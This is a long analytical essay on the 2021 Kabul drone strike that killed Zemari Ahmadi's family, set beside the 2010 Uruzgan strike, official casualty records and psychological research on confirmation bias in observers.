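On 26 August, while the last US troops in Afghanistan were evacuating people through Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 of the troops and about 170 Afghans at one of the gates. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that his people received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the drone strike, some of which conflicted. The reported threats included rockets, suicide vests and car bombs, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly.

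The Over-the-Horizon Strike Cell was responsible for finding the attackers. According to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald, the cell's analysts and drone operators worked from a base in Qatar. Several days earlier, McKenzie had given the cell's commander authority to strike. The commander stayed in close touch with Major General Christopher Donahue, who led the troops at the airport.

The cell's best lead was a compound, about three miles from the airport, that ISIS-K planners were thought to be using. As many as six Reapers watched it that morning. At 8:52 Ahmadi's Corolla pulled up, two men got out and took a bag from a third, and the car drove away. The cell followed it for the rest of the day without knowing who the driver was.

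A car of the make and colour being sought had stopped at the suspected ISIS-K address. This was weak evidence, because Corollas are common in Kabul and the address was probably wrong. The Times found that the building was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, who had asked him to collect a laptop. A senior military official later said that the ISIS-K house might have been a neighbouring one.

The warnings may have been accurate, since ISIS-K did fire rockets at the airport the next day. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that the attack took place about 200 metres from the compound, and that Times journalists identified the car used to launch the rockets as a white Toyota. The cell quickly made the mistake of linking the warnings to Ahmadi, and then had eight hours to discover the error.

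### Eight hours of errands

Central Command's briefing gives the times of the stops. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) and the investigation documents that Khan obtained show how the analysts interpreted the stops.

| Time | What the drones showed | Hostile reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A man handed over a bag at the compound | A bomb, since the airport bomber had used a black backpack | The laptop |
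| 11:19 | Men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | A possible match for a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | A delivery to the aid organisation's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Several men loaded the boot | Explosives | Water containers that Ahmadi was taking home |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | Three men got out at separate stops | Further movements by the suspected plotters | Colleagues going home from work |
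| All day | The car took an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras | Errands and lifts |

US forces received the report about supplies at about the time the men were unloading the car. The coincidence resembles the apparent match between radio talk and movement at Uruzgan. The cell was likely to find such a match even with an innocent driver, because so many reports were coming in and the car kept stopping to load and unload.

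The analysts also inferred a lot from how people handled objects. They judged one package to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and described five men "gingerly" loading a box. But people also handle laptops and heavy water containers carefully. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. Because the Taliban and ISIS-K were enemies, a driver with a bomb in the boot had a reason to avoid one, so the stop should have counted slightly in Ahmadi's favour.

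The car spent more than three and a half hours at the aid organisation's office over two visits. Commanders did not know whose office it was, and they would probably have learned more by finding out than from the rest of the day's video.

*Pentagon reverses itself, calls deadly Kabul strike an error* (Air Force Times, 2021) quotes McKenzie as saying that the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence led to the strike. But the water containers looked like bombs mainly because the car had stopped at the compound that morning. The later observations depended on the first, so they could not add up as independent evidence would.

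### The last two minutes

At 4:51 Ahmadi backed into the walled courtyard of the home his family shared with three related families. Published estimates of its distance from the airport range from one to two miles, and McKenzie said his people feared the car could get there within moments. One official told investigators he thought the people moving around the courtyard were part of the plot, largely because someone had shut the gate right after the car entered and someone else was running.

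One of the investigation's interviewees said that new intelligence by then indicated the airport attack would not come until the next day. If so, the cell had more time than its commanders later suggested. But the officers were afraid of losing the car, and they thought the courtyard walls would protect people in the street. They also reasoned that a strike in traffic, or a bomb going off there, would kill more bystanders.

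The rules required "reasonable certainty" both that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be hurt. According to the NZ Herald, the operators scanned the courtyard for a few minutes and saw only one man with the driver. Donahue asked several questions and agreed to the strike. According to Central Command's timeline, the missile hit at 4:53, two minutes after the car arrived.

The Times sued for the drone video and in January 2022 obtained about 25 minutes of it, without sound. Savage and colleagues describe a blurry, shorter figure in white beside a taller one in black, visible about two and a half minutes before the explosion. The picture from the other drone shuddered 21 seconds before the explosion, possibly from the missile launch. So the cell had roughly two minutes to notice the small figure and hold fire. Relatives said that children ran out to greet Ahmadi and that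 one got into the car. The video shows someone opening a front door just before the blast.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and said that the child was "100% not obvious". He told reporters, "You have to be looking for it" (Lambert, 2021, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). Many viewers would probably have missed a figure that small, but the rules of engagement required the cell to look for it, because the last look is meant to find people nobody expects to be there.

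The camera could not capture the whole courtyard. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, quotes an admission in the military's files that the "trees and courtyard overhang limited visibility angles". The operators' failure to see children was therefore weak evidence that there were none, as was the screeners' count of "no females" at Uruzgan.

Seconds after the launch, the operators saw more figures approaching the car. The CIA was also watching through its own drone. In *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report that the agency sent an urgent warning about civilians, possibly including children inside the car, when the missile was already in flight. They could not establish whether the military had told the agency it was about to fire.

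### What the inspector general found

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered Said's review in September 2021, after Central Command had finished its own. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved. His report is secret, but the Air Force Inspector General's short fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, sets out the conclusions. Said found that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" had led to the deaths. He found no violation of law, including the law of war, and concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat.

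JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) lists the failure to notice the child as one of the errors. Said did not single out anyone for blame. He described "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

At his press conference, Said accepted that the cell could have read the same intelligence "as benign", but he thought its conclusion was "not unreasonable" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Both can be true of the individual steps, because most of the cell's readings made sense if it was following the right car. They are harder to reconcile for the day as a whole, because a reasonable observer with eight hours would have gone back to check that it was the right car.

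The fact sheet lists three recommendations for strikes in cities and under time pressure:

- procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias
- wider sharing of what is known about the mission while it is under way
- a review of how strike cells check for civilians.

Said wanted a better cross-check, with people asking "what else could it be?" No published recommendation after Uruzgan had given anyone that task. The fact sheet does not specify who should ask the question or whether that person could stop a strike.

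Sharing information more widely might have brought the CIA's warning to the cell sooner, but it could also spread an initial mistake to everyone involved. The screeners at Uruzgan, for example, may have benefited from not hearing the JTAC.

Critics thought the review too narrow. The Intercept (2021) complained that Said had not shared the specific intelligence behind the strike, and called the evidence used for such attacks "often razor thin". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected to his repeated advice not to generalise from a "very unique" case. Said had reasoned that most strikes planned from a distance allow more time.

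Lack of time explains the missed child better than it explains the misread errands. McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", which fits the eight hours of following the car, but later in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure", which fits the two minutes in the courtyard. Savage and colleagues also report that military reviews of air strikes in Iraq and Syria repeatedly show a similar bias, so the case was less unusual than Said suggested.

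### What the released documents add

Khan's account draws on 66 partly blacked-out pages from Central Command's AR 15-6 investigation, the same kind of inquiry that McHale led. Investigators finished the Kabul inquiry about a week and a half after the strike. According to sworn statements, several officials and strike team members knew within 20 minutes of the explosion that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Two to three hours after the explosion, analysts going through the video frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead. An officer reported this to Donahue and Rear Admiral Peter Vasely, the other top commander in Afghanistan.

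Later that day Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. In a further statement it conceded that there might have been some, but left out the three children and pointed to "powerful" explosions after the missile hit. Said attributed the false statements to haste and saw no sign of anyone "twisting information". The documents don't prove him wrong, because they don't show what the people drafting the statements had been told. But the information had reached two senior officers, so haste alone doesn't explain the false statements.

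Officials also treated the fireball as proof that the car had carried a bomb. Four days after the strike, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was still citing secondary explosions. The Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike* calls this another case of confirmation bias. Experts consulted by the first investigation disagreed about the source of the flames. Central Command later decided that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

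Hina Shamsi, an ACLU lawyer representing the victims' families, said the documents made clear that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". The documents show more plainly that people saw what they expected. After the bombing and 60 warnings, an analyst could have mistaken a water container for a bomb even if they dreaded finding one.

### Discipline and compensation

Said left commanders to decide whether to punish anyone. In December 2021 Austin accepted his senior commanders' recommendations, none of which called for disciplinary action. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said he did not "anticipate there being issues of personal accountability" (quoted in Beyond Culture's *The Rationale*). After Uruzgan, by contrast, McChrystal had disciplined six officers.

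The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) also examined whether the strike had followed department policy, but it is classified, so its conclusion is not public. The month the report was issued, the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce civilian harm that included measures against confirmation bias.

In October 2021 the Pentagon promised the families condolence payments and help to leave Afghanistan. Shamsi said a few months later that the families were putting their safety ahead of any talks about money. Some relatives have since moved to the United States, including Ahmadi's brother Emal, whose three-year-old daughter Malika died in the strike. Khan reported in January 2023 that none of the surviving relatives had received any money for the strike, and they still had not by May.

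### Kabul and Uruzgan compared

| | Uruzgan, 2010 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first hypothesis | The JTAC's early judgment, with intercepts that nobody had tied to the vehicles | Warnings about a white Corolla and a suspected ISIS-K compound |
| Length of watching | More than three and a half hours | About eight hours |
| Time pressure | Fear of encirclement, while the vehicles drove away | Fear of a second airport attack, which one report put off until the next day |
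| Independent analysts | Screeners in Florida, who could not hear the JTAC | CIA observers with a separate drone |
| What revealed the error | Bright clothing, seen by a helicopter crew during the attack | Journalists' interviews and video evidence, published 12 days later |

The first hypothesis in Kabul had better support. It came from many reports and included a type of car, while the JTAC at Khod had nothing so specific. Yet the two mistakes were alike, because in both places the enemy was preparing to attack and the Americans applied a sound general warning to people who had nothing to do with it.

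The Kabul cell watched for more than twice as long as the Predator crew at Uruzgan, in daylight, and had several drones at the start, so poor night-time imagery cannot fully explain the Uruzgan strike. Both groups were under time pressure, but it did not prevent either from testing its belief earlier. The Predator crew could have said beforehand which turn by the convoy would prove them wrong, and the Kabul cell could have tried to identify the office.

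The outside analysts failed to prevent the two strikes for different reasons. At Uruzgan, the crew played down the screeners' early report of children. "I really doubt that children call," the sensor operator muttered, in the transcript quoted by Geographical Imaginations. In Kabul, the CIA's warning came too late for anyone to consider, and it is unknown whether the cell would have believed an earlier one. The public has a transcript of the Predator crew's conversation, but not their video. The released video of the Kabul strike covers the last minutes and doesn't include what was said, so an analyst there may have raised doubts that have not been made public.

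The Uruzgan error came to light quickly because Americans were close enough to see the victims. After the Kabul strike, analysts could tell from the video within hours that children had died, but not that Ahmadi was innocent, because a terrorist could also have a family. Times reporters established his innocence by talking to more than a dozen of his relatives and colleagues and examining video of his day. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after they published. If Ahmadi had lived somewhere reporters could not reach, the military might still count him as an ISIS-K bomber.

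## How often mistaken identity appears in the Pentagon's casualty records

The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes show how observers can mistake civilians for fighters, but two strikes are too few to show how often this happens. The largest set of official records on the question comes from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, who later obtained the Kabul documents, spent years obtaining these records for a New York Times series published in December 2021. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces the series.

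Khan first filed a freedom-of-information request about a single house in Mosul and received a dozen partly blacked-out pages. She then asked for thousands more files and sued when the military refused to speed up her requests. The Times received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of possible civilian casualties from strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. In each one, military staff had decided whether it was "more likely than not" that a strike had harmed civilians. They accepted 216 of these cases as credible.

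The military's records list misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases, or about nine if the figure refers to the 216. Khan also visited the sites of 60 strikes that the military had accepted as credible, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at these sites and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

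Her figure rests on only six cases, which are 17 per cent of the 35 credible strikes for which she found both the exact place and witnesses. She also did much of this work in Mosul, where she had the contacts to work safely. But there is good reason to think the military's figure is too low. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. They relied mainly on aerial video, which can show a body but not whether the dead person was a fighter.

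Other errors were more common than mistaken identity. Failing to notice civilians at all was a factor in a fifth of the military's cases and 37 per cent of those Khan examined on the ground. In more than half of the credible cases, somebody entered the target area after the aircraft had fired. A final check before firing could not have detected them, though Khan argues that a wider camera view could have prevented many of these deaths.

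### Where confirmation bias comes in

Khan writes that the documents repeatedly point to confirmation bias as a better explanation than confusion for misidentifications. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told the Times that confirmation bias was "a real concern" and cited the Kabul strike. But the 4 and 17 per cent figures are for misidentification in general, which can have other causes, such as an out-of-date report or a wrong address.

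The house in Khan's first request belonged to Basim Razzo. The coalition bombed it in 2015, believing it was a car-bomb factory, and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Observers had watched the family for a total of 95 minutes over several weeks. According to the file, they saw "no overtly nefarious activity". When somebody opened the gate for a guest, they noted that this was consistent with how an Islamic State headquarters worked. They also took seeing no women as confirmation, although women in the household rarely went out while Islamic State ruled the city. The military later acknowledged that it might have confused the house with a compound next door.

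The military had planned this strike in advance and vetted it at a high level, so haste doesn't explain it. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned long ahead as in others.

In Ramadi, in November 2015, US forces struck a building and killed a child after observers saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they believed was an Islamic State fighting position. Analysts in Qatar later reviewed 17 minutes of grainy pre-strike footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was "a person of small stature" who looked, next to the adult, as a child would.

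The reviewers had a better screen, more time, and knew something might have gone wrong. But people who expect a fighting position are more likely to see a heavy object there as supplies than as a child. A count of civilians mistaken for fighters could miss this case because the observers mistook the child for an object.

### Lewis's figures from Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, analysed civilian casualties in Afghanistan and found a much larger share of mistaken identity. In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, he attributes to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there.

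One of his examples involved no drone. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which insurgents had attacked them. Insurgents had attacked every day of the previous week. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four other people, all aged 6 to 17. The victims had been cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The district police told the unit within an hour.

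| Evidence | Part played by misidentification | How people usually learned who the victims were |
|---|---|---|
| Military files, Iraq and Syria | 4% of cases | Video from the air |
| Khan's site visits | 17% of cases; nearly a third of deaths and injuries | Interviews and documents on the ground |
| Lewis, Afghanistan | About half of civilian casualties | Often from troops, police or residents nearby |

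The share is higher where somebody could find out who had died, which suggests that many mistakes are missing from the official files on Iraq and Syria. But the wars also differed. Lewis's figure includes shootings by soldiers on the ground, who in Afghanistan often fired in self-defence at people they only suspected of being hostile.

### Were drones worse than crewed aircraft?

In 2013 Lewis completed a classified study of drone strikes for the Joint Staff, using data on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the published summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan* (2013), drone strikes were "an order of magnitude" more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties "per engagement", but the two caused about the same number of casualties "per incident".

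These statements seemed contradictory until Lewis explained the terms to Gregory, who published the explanation in *Playing a blinder* (Geographical Imaginations). An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Drone engagements were therefore ten times as likely to harm civilians, but the toll per incident was similar.

This doesn't mean that drones hurt more people overall, because they accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of all weapon releases from aircraft in that period. If each release had been a separate engagement, a tenfold rate would make drones responsible for between a third and two-fifths of the strikes that harmed civilians. The ratio also doesn't show how often drone strikes harmed civilians, since it would be the same for 10 per cent against 1 per cent as for 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent.

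The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that nobody outside the government could check the finding, because the data and the study's definitions of "civilian" and "casualty" were secret. Readers of her post added that parts of the Air Force had reasons to prefer crewed aircraft, and that the two kinds of aircraft might have flown different missions. This last objection is the most serious. A jet crew called to a firefight may be attacking people who are visibly shooting, while a drone crew may have to judge a man's intentions from how he walks. The drone crew would then make more mistakes even if it were just as careful.

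Gregory also pointed out that many crewed aircraft attacked targets that a drone had found and followed. At Uruzgan, for example, the Predator crew watched and the helicopters fired. If the study classed strikes by the aircraft that fired, it would have counted mistakes like this against crewed aircraft, and the comparison would be of little use for judging the effect of watching through a drone.

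Lewis told Gregory that he wouldn't necessarily expect the same ratio elsewhere, but he did expect some of the causes to recur unless somebody dealt with them. He and a co-author blamed limited training in avoiding civilian harm. In his later report for CNA, he also pointed to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and argued that the drone's reputation for precision had lulled forces into inadequate targeting procedures. These explanations fit what happened at Uruzgan, but they concern the system around the drone more than the beliefs of its crew.

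### An analyst's doubt in Helmand

On 6 April 2011, within the period Lewis studied, a drone strike killed two Americans. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the strike from a military investigation. Taliban fighters had ambushed a Marine patrol in the Sangin valley, and another crew at Creech had a Predator overhead within seven minutes. Marines at a nearby base asked the crew to look for their men along the road and for insurgents to the west. The patrol's lieutenant reported all his men were within 50 yards of the road, but some had moved more than 200 yards away.

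The pilot saw three figures lying in a poppy field. He first warned that they could be animals, then saw muzzle flashes and was sure they were the enemy. An Air Force analyst in Indiana, watching the same video, typed that they were "friendlies" and were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. Almost immediately, he wrote that he couldn't tell who they were, but he remained certain that they were shooting west.

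The analyst's messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who both thought the men were firing east, at the Marines. The trainee asked him to "double check" and did not pass his report to the crew. The analyst couldn't hear the radio traffic that showed a strike was imminent. Eight minutes after the pilot reported the flashes, the Marines at the base authorised him to fire. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

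When the pilot watched the recording, he couldn't understand how he had seen "exactly the opposite" in his seat. He knew by then who the men were, but hindsight can't explain the analyst's reading, because the analyst typed it before the missile launch. The pilot had been told to expect insurgents west of the road, and this probably shaped how he saw the flashes.

The Marines also had rules that discouraged objections. The battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts, because men under fire could die during a delay. The analysts said they had learned in training not to intervene when US troops were in danger unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, still thought they should have pressed their concerns harder. He put much of the blame on the lieutenant.

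Even when someone reports a doubt, officers may not act on it. Before a strike on a supposed chemical weapons plant in Mosul in March 2016, surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target. Officers classed them as "transient" and planned to attack at night. According to the file Khan obtained, a representative of the US Agency for International Development warned that the children probably lived there. The officers dismissed her concern, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family who had sat down to dinner.

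The military knew at once that it had killed the wrong people in Helmand, because it keeps track of its own troops. If the three people in the video had been Afghan farmers, the military might have recorded the attack as a successful strike on three insurgents. Friendly-fire counts are therefore more complete than counts of civilian casualties. Lewis reports that friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That shows how often misidentification can occur even when victims wear uniforms, but it is a share of casualties and doesn't measure the proportion of attacks that were mistaken.

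### What never reaches the files

The military opens a casualty file when it notices possible harm to civilians or, more often, when an outsider alleges it. Mistaken identity is especially easy to miss. Lewis and Vavrichek explain in *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016) that people who believe they have killed combatants don't report civilian casualties. In July 2008, US aircraft attacked a group of Afghans walking to a wedding in Deh Bala. A spokesman denied that any civilians had died, and the military learned otherwise only after local people found and identified the bodies.

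Even when someone alleges civilian deaths, the military may not record them. In January 2017 a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul killed 16 civilians in three homes. Khan found that the military had dismissed the case after reviewing 82 seconds of video. Observers had seen a wounded man being helped from the ruins, but judged him to be a fighter because of what they believed about the building. That judgment then made the belief harder to correct. The military acknowledged the deaths in 2020, after the Times had pursued the case for years.

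The newest official figures also depend on who counts as a civilian. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, all in strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that two attacks caused more than 140 of these deaths. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often strikes went wrong.

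The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone killed in US air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon maintains that none were civilians. If the military treats everybody on a boat as a legitimate target, its records can't include a case of mistaken identity there. Government officials quoted by Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that dozens of other victims from 2025 are also unaccounted for.

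Better figures may be harder to get in future. In 2025, the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's 2022 programme for reducing civilian harm, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also cut civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

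Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting from strikes instead of allegations. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal surveyed 103 strike sites in two towns south of Mosul and one district of the city. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition was claiming. In about half of those cases, or roughly one strike in ten overall, they found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. Some of these strikes may have hit buildings that fighters had recently left, and Khan and Gopal knew little about the intelligence behind them. Of the sources cited here, the survey comes closest to giving a rate of mistaken identity, though it covered only a small part of the war.

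Even a complete survey of bombed buildings would leave out cancelled strikes. The file on a March 2017 strike in Mosul contains a rare record of decisions to hold fire. Operators twice aborted a weapon release because civilians had entered the camera's view. They then fired, and shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart. If they had called off the strike after the second abort, there would have been no casualty and probably no file.

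It is impossible to judge the last look before a strike from casualty records alone, because they leave out the strikes it prevented. Suppose the records for one year show ten strikes on misidentified civilians. Observers might have nominated ten wrong targets and caught none of the mistakes, or nominated fifty and caught forty. The casualty records would be the same in both cases, but in the second the last look would have prevented four-fifths of the mistaken strikes. To tell the difference, the military would have to record the strikes it called off and try to establish who the people were. Some would turn out to be fighters, so the record would also show how often caution had spared them.

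## Why longer watching can strengthen a false belief

The colonel who said of his drone crews "We own time" assumed that watching longer gave them a better chance of noticing a mistake. Researchers can't test this assumption with casualty records, but they can test parts of it with experiments.

Looking more times can make a well-designed machine less likely to confirm something false. *AeroBelief* (2026) simulates software that searches for targets from the air. When a single positive look was enough, the software confirmed something false in 30.42 per cent of 4,320 tasks. When it needed two positive looks and a set level of probability, the figure fell to 0.67 per cent, and the average number of looks rose from about 18 to 26. But the software also has to take account of looks that find nothing, which people often have trouble doing. A version that ignored those looks confirmed only 111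 targets, against 3,629 for one that used them.

### Testing only what one expects to find

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to work out the rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Each yes would make the guess feel safer, although any three increasing numbers would get a yes. Trying 1, 2, 9 would show that the guess was too narrow.

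In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) reported that only six of 29 people found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced none. Those nine announced another wrong rule even though they knew they had already been confident in one that was wrong. Wason concluded that these nine were unable or unwilling to test their ideas.

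Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought psychologists were too quick to call this a bias. They described a "positive test strategy", which means checking cases where one expects to find the thing in question, and which is often sensible. A mechanic who suspects a flat battery tests the battery, and if it is charged, the mechanic knows the suspicion was wrong. Wason's task was unusual because the wrong guesses tended to be narrower versions of the true rule, so the tests people naturally chose could hardly ever show that a guess was wrong.

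The JTAC at Khod was therefore partly right to send the Predator crew to look for weapons. A mortar or a mounted gun would have been strong evidence that the convoy was hostile, and finding none could have counted against that belief. The crew repeatedly found none, but decided that the men had hidden their rifles. Looking for weapons did less harm than refusing to learn from their absence. Treating the dawn prayer and the supposed lookouts as signs of hostility was closer to Wason's task, because frightened travellers would also have prayed and kept watch.

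### Early guesses from poor pictures

A poor first view can also make something harder to recognise later. In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people blurred pictures that gradually came into focus. Those who began with a blurrier picture were slower to recognise it than those who began with a clearer one. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* explains that people make errors when a picture is degraded, and that these errors interfere with recognition even after the picture improves.

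The people who started with more blur saw everything the others saw and more, but they did worse, probably because the extra viewing gave them time to form a wrong guess that they then had to abandon. Heuer (1999) applied this result to intelligence work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA. An analyst who follows a problem from its first unclear signs may be at a disadvantage compared with someone who first sees it when the evidence is better.

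The Predator crew followed the convoy from darkness into daylight, which put them in the position Heuer worried about. An observer's first guess can also come from someone else. In a murder case described in *GenAI Mirage* (2023), an expert examined surveillance footage to establish whether a car had carried a passenger. The footage contained a reflection and patches of false colour caused by video compression, and he said he could make out a face. When researchers showed the images to college students without telling them about the case and asked what they saw, only two answers definitely identified a face.

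The comparison is suggestive, but the expert and the students differed in more than what they knew about the case. He had training, and someone had hired him to find an answer. A better experiment would compare the same experts' judgments with and without knowledge of the case.

In 2006 the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match several years earlier. The examiners did not know this. They were told that the FBI had wrongly matched the pair after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and that they should ignore this background and judge the prints alone. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

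Five people is a very small sample, and the false story was an unusually strong hint. But the prints had not changed, and the examiners had no obvious stake in either answer. The hint also steered them away from a match, so context does not always make people see more than is there.

Most drone video is much less clear than a fingerprint. In *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, participants made many errors even when they knew the person on the screen and had a limited set of names to choose from. Only three of the seven participants who appeared in the footage recognised themselves. Moving video seems to have made participants more cautious, and they misidentified familiar people less often in it than in still images. Recognising an acquaintance is a different task from telling a child from an adult, but viewers of such pictures clearly have to guess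 a lot.

### Image analysts with a suggested answer

Krebs (2023) argues in *Above the law* that aerial images only move human bias into the interpretation of the images, although armed forces have tended to treat them as a way to remove subjectivity. She adds that experts are prone to this bias too, and that they often overestimate how precisely they can judge risks.

An experiment with working image analysts supports her. In *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues gave ten analysts six problems based on spectral images, which show how strongly a surface absorbs different wavelengths of light. Each problem came with a suggested answer, such as that a petrochemical plant was polluting the coast with a particular chemical. The evidence supported the suggested answer in three problems and contradicted it in the other three.

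Five analysts worked as they liked. The other five had to fill in a form that set out each step from the suggested cause to the data, and list what else could have produced it. For instance, a similar chemical might absorb the same light, or the sensor might be faulty.

| Analysts' verdicts | Worked as they liked | Listed other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a true suggestion | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
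| Accepted a false suggestion | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Other causes considered per false suggestion | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Average time per problem | 19 minutes | 31 minutes |

The analysts had not chosen the suggested answers and had no reason to prefer them. Being asked about an answer seems to have been enough to make them accept it too readily. More experienced analysts did no better, though none of the ten was a novice.

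A colleague of the researchers suggested that the analysts may have been prudent rather than biased, because missing a chemical spill can kill people, while a false alarm only wastes some effort. The Predator pilot defended his reports similarly when he called flanking "the most conservative call". Lehner and colleagues reply that prudence doesn't fit all of the problems in their study, and doesn't explain why the analysts who used the form did better. It would also have been a poor excuse over Khod, where a false alarm could kill the people in the vehicles.

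The experiment was small, and one problem, about an oil leak, produced an especially large difference. The analysts who used the form also spent about 60 per cent longer on each problem, which may have helped them. They got no extra data, so if the time did help, it was because they spent it thinking of other explanations, which the Predator crew also had plenty of time to do.

### A model of misread signs

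*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a mathematical model of what happens when people misread new evidence to fit what they already believe. A simplified example of a convoy illustrates the model.

Suppose that everyone in the convoy is a civilian. An observer occasionally sees a sign that points to either civilians or fighters. Each sign is correct with probability *t*, independently of the others. The observer keeps a running count of the signs for each side and leans towards whichever side is ahead. They correctly read every sign that agrees with their leaning, but misread each contrary sign with probability *q*. They don't know they are misreading signs, so they trust their count.

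Suppose an observer watching civilians already leans towards thinking they are fighters. Out of 100 signs, 70 correctly point to civilians and 30 wrongly point to fighters. The observer accepts all 30 but misreads half of the 70 as hostile, which makes 65 hostile readings and 35 civilian ones. The observer's count therefore shifts further towards fighters as more signs come in, even though the signs favour civilians by more than two to one.

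The general condition follows from the same sum. To be read as civilian, a sign must point to civilians and escape misreading, which has probability *t* × (1 − *q*). More watching pushes the observer towards the false belief when this is less than one half. Rearranged, the condition is:

*q* > 1 − 1/(2*t*)

For *t* = 0.7 the threshold is 0.29, so an observer who misreads three in ten contrary signs is just above it. Below the threshold, an observer who watches for long enough will recover from the false belief.

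Above the threshold, the observer can still be lucky, because a run of civilian readings might wipe out the hostile lead. To find the chance of this, let *r* be the probability that a lead ever shrinks by one. The next reading is civilian with probability 0.35, and then the lead shrinks at once. Otherwise, with probability 0.65, it grows by one. It must then shrink twice to get below where it started, and the chance of that is *r* × *r*. So:

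*r* = 0.35 + 0.65*r*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. The smaller one applies because a lead that tends to grow may never disappear. An observer who has seen three more hostile signs than civilian ones returns to even odds only if that lead eventually falls to two, then to one, then to zero. The probability of all three drops is (0.35/0.65)³, or about 16 per cent, so the chance of never returning to even odds is about 84 per cent, however long the observer watches.

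An observer who read every sign correctly would be certain to return eventually, and would need only seven or eight more signs on average.

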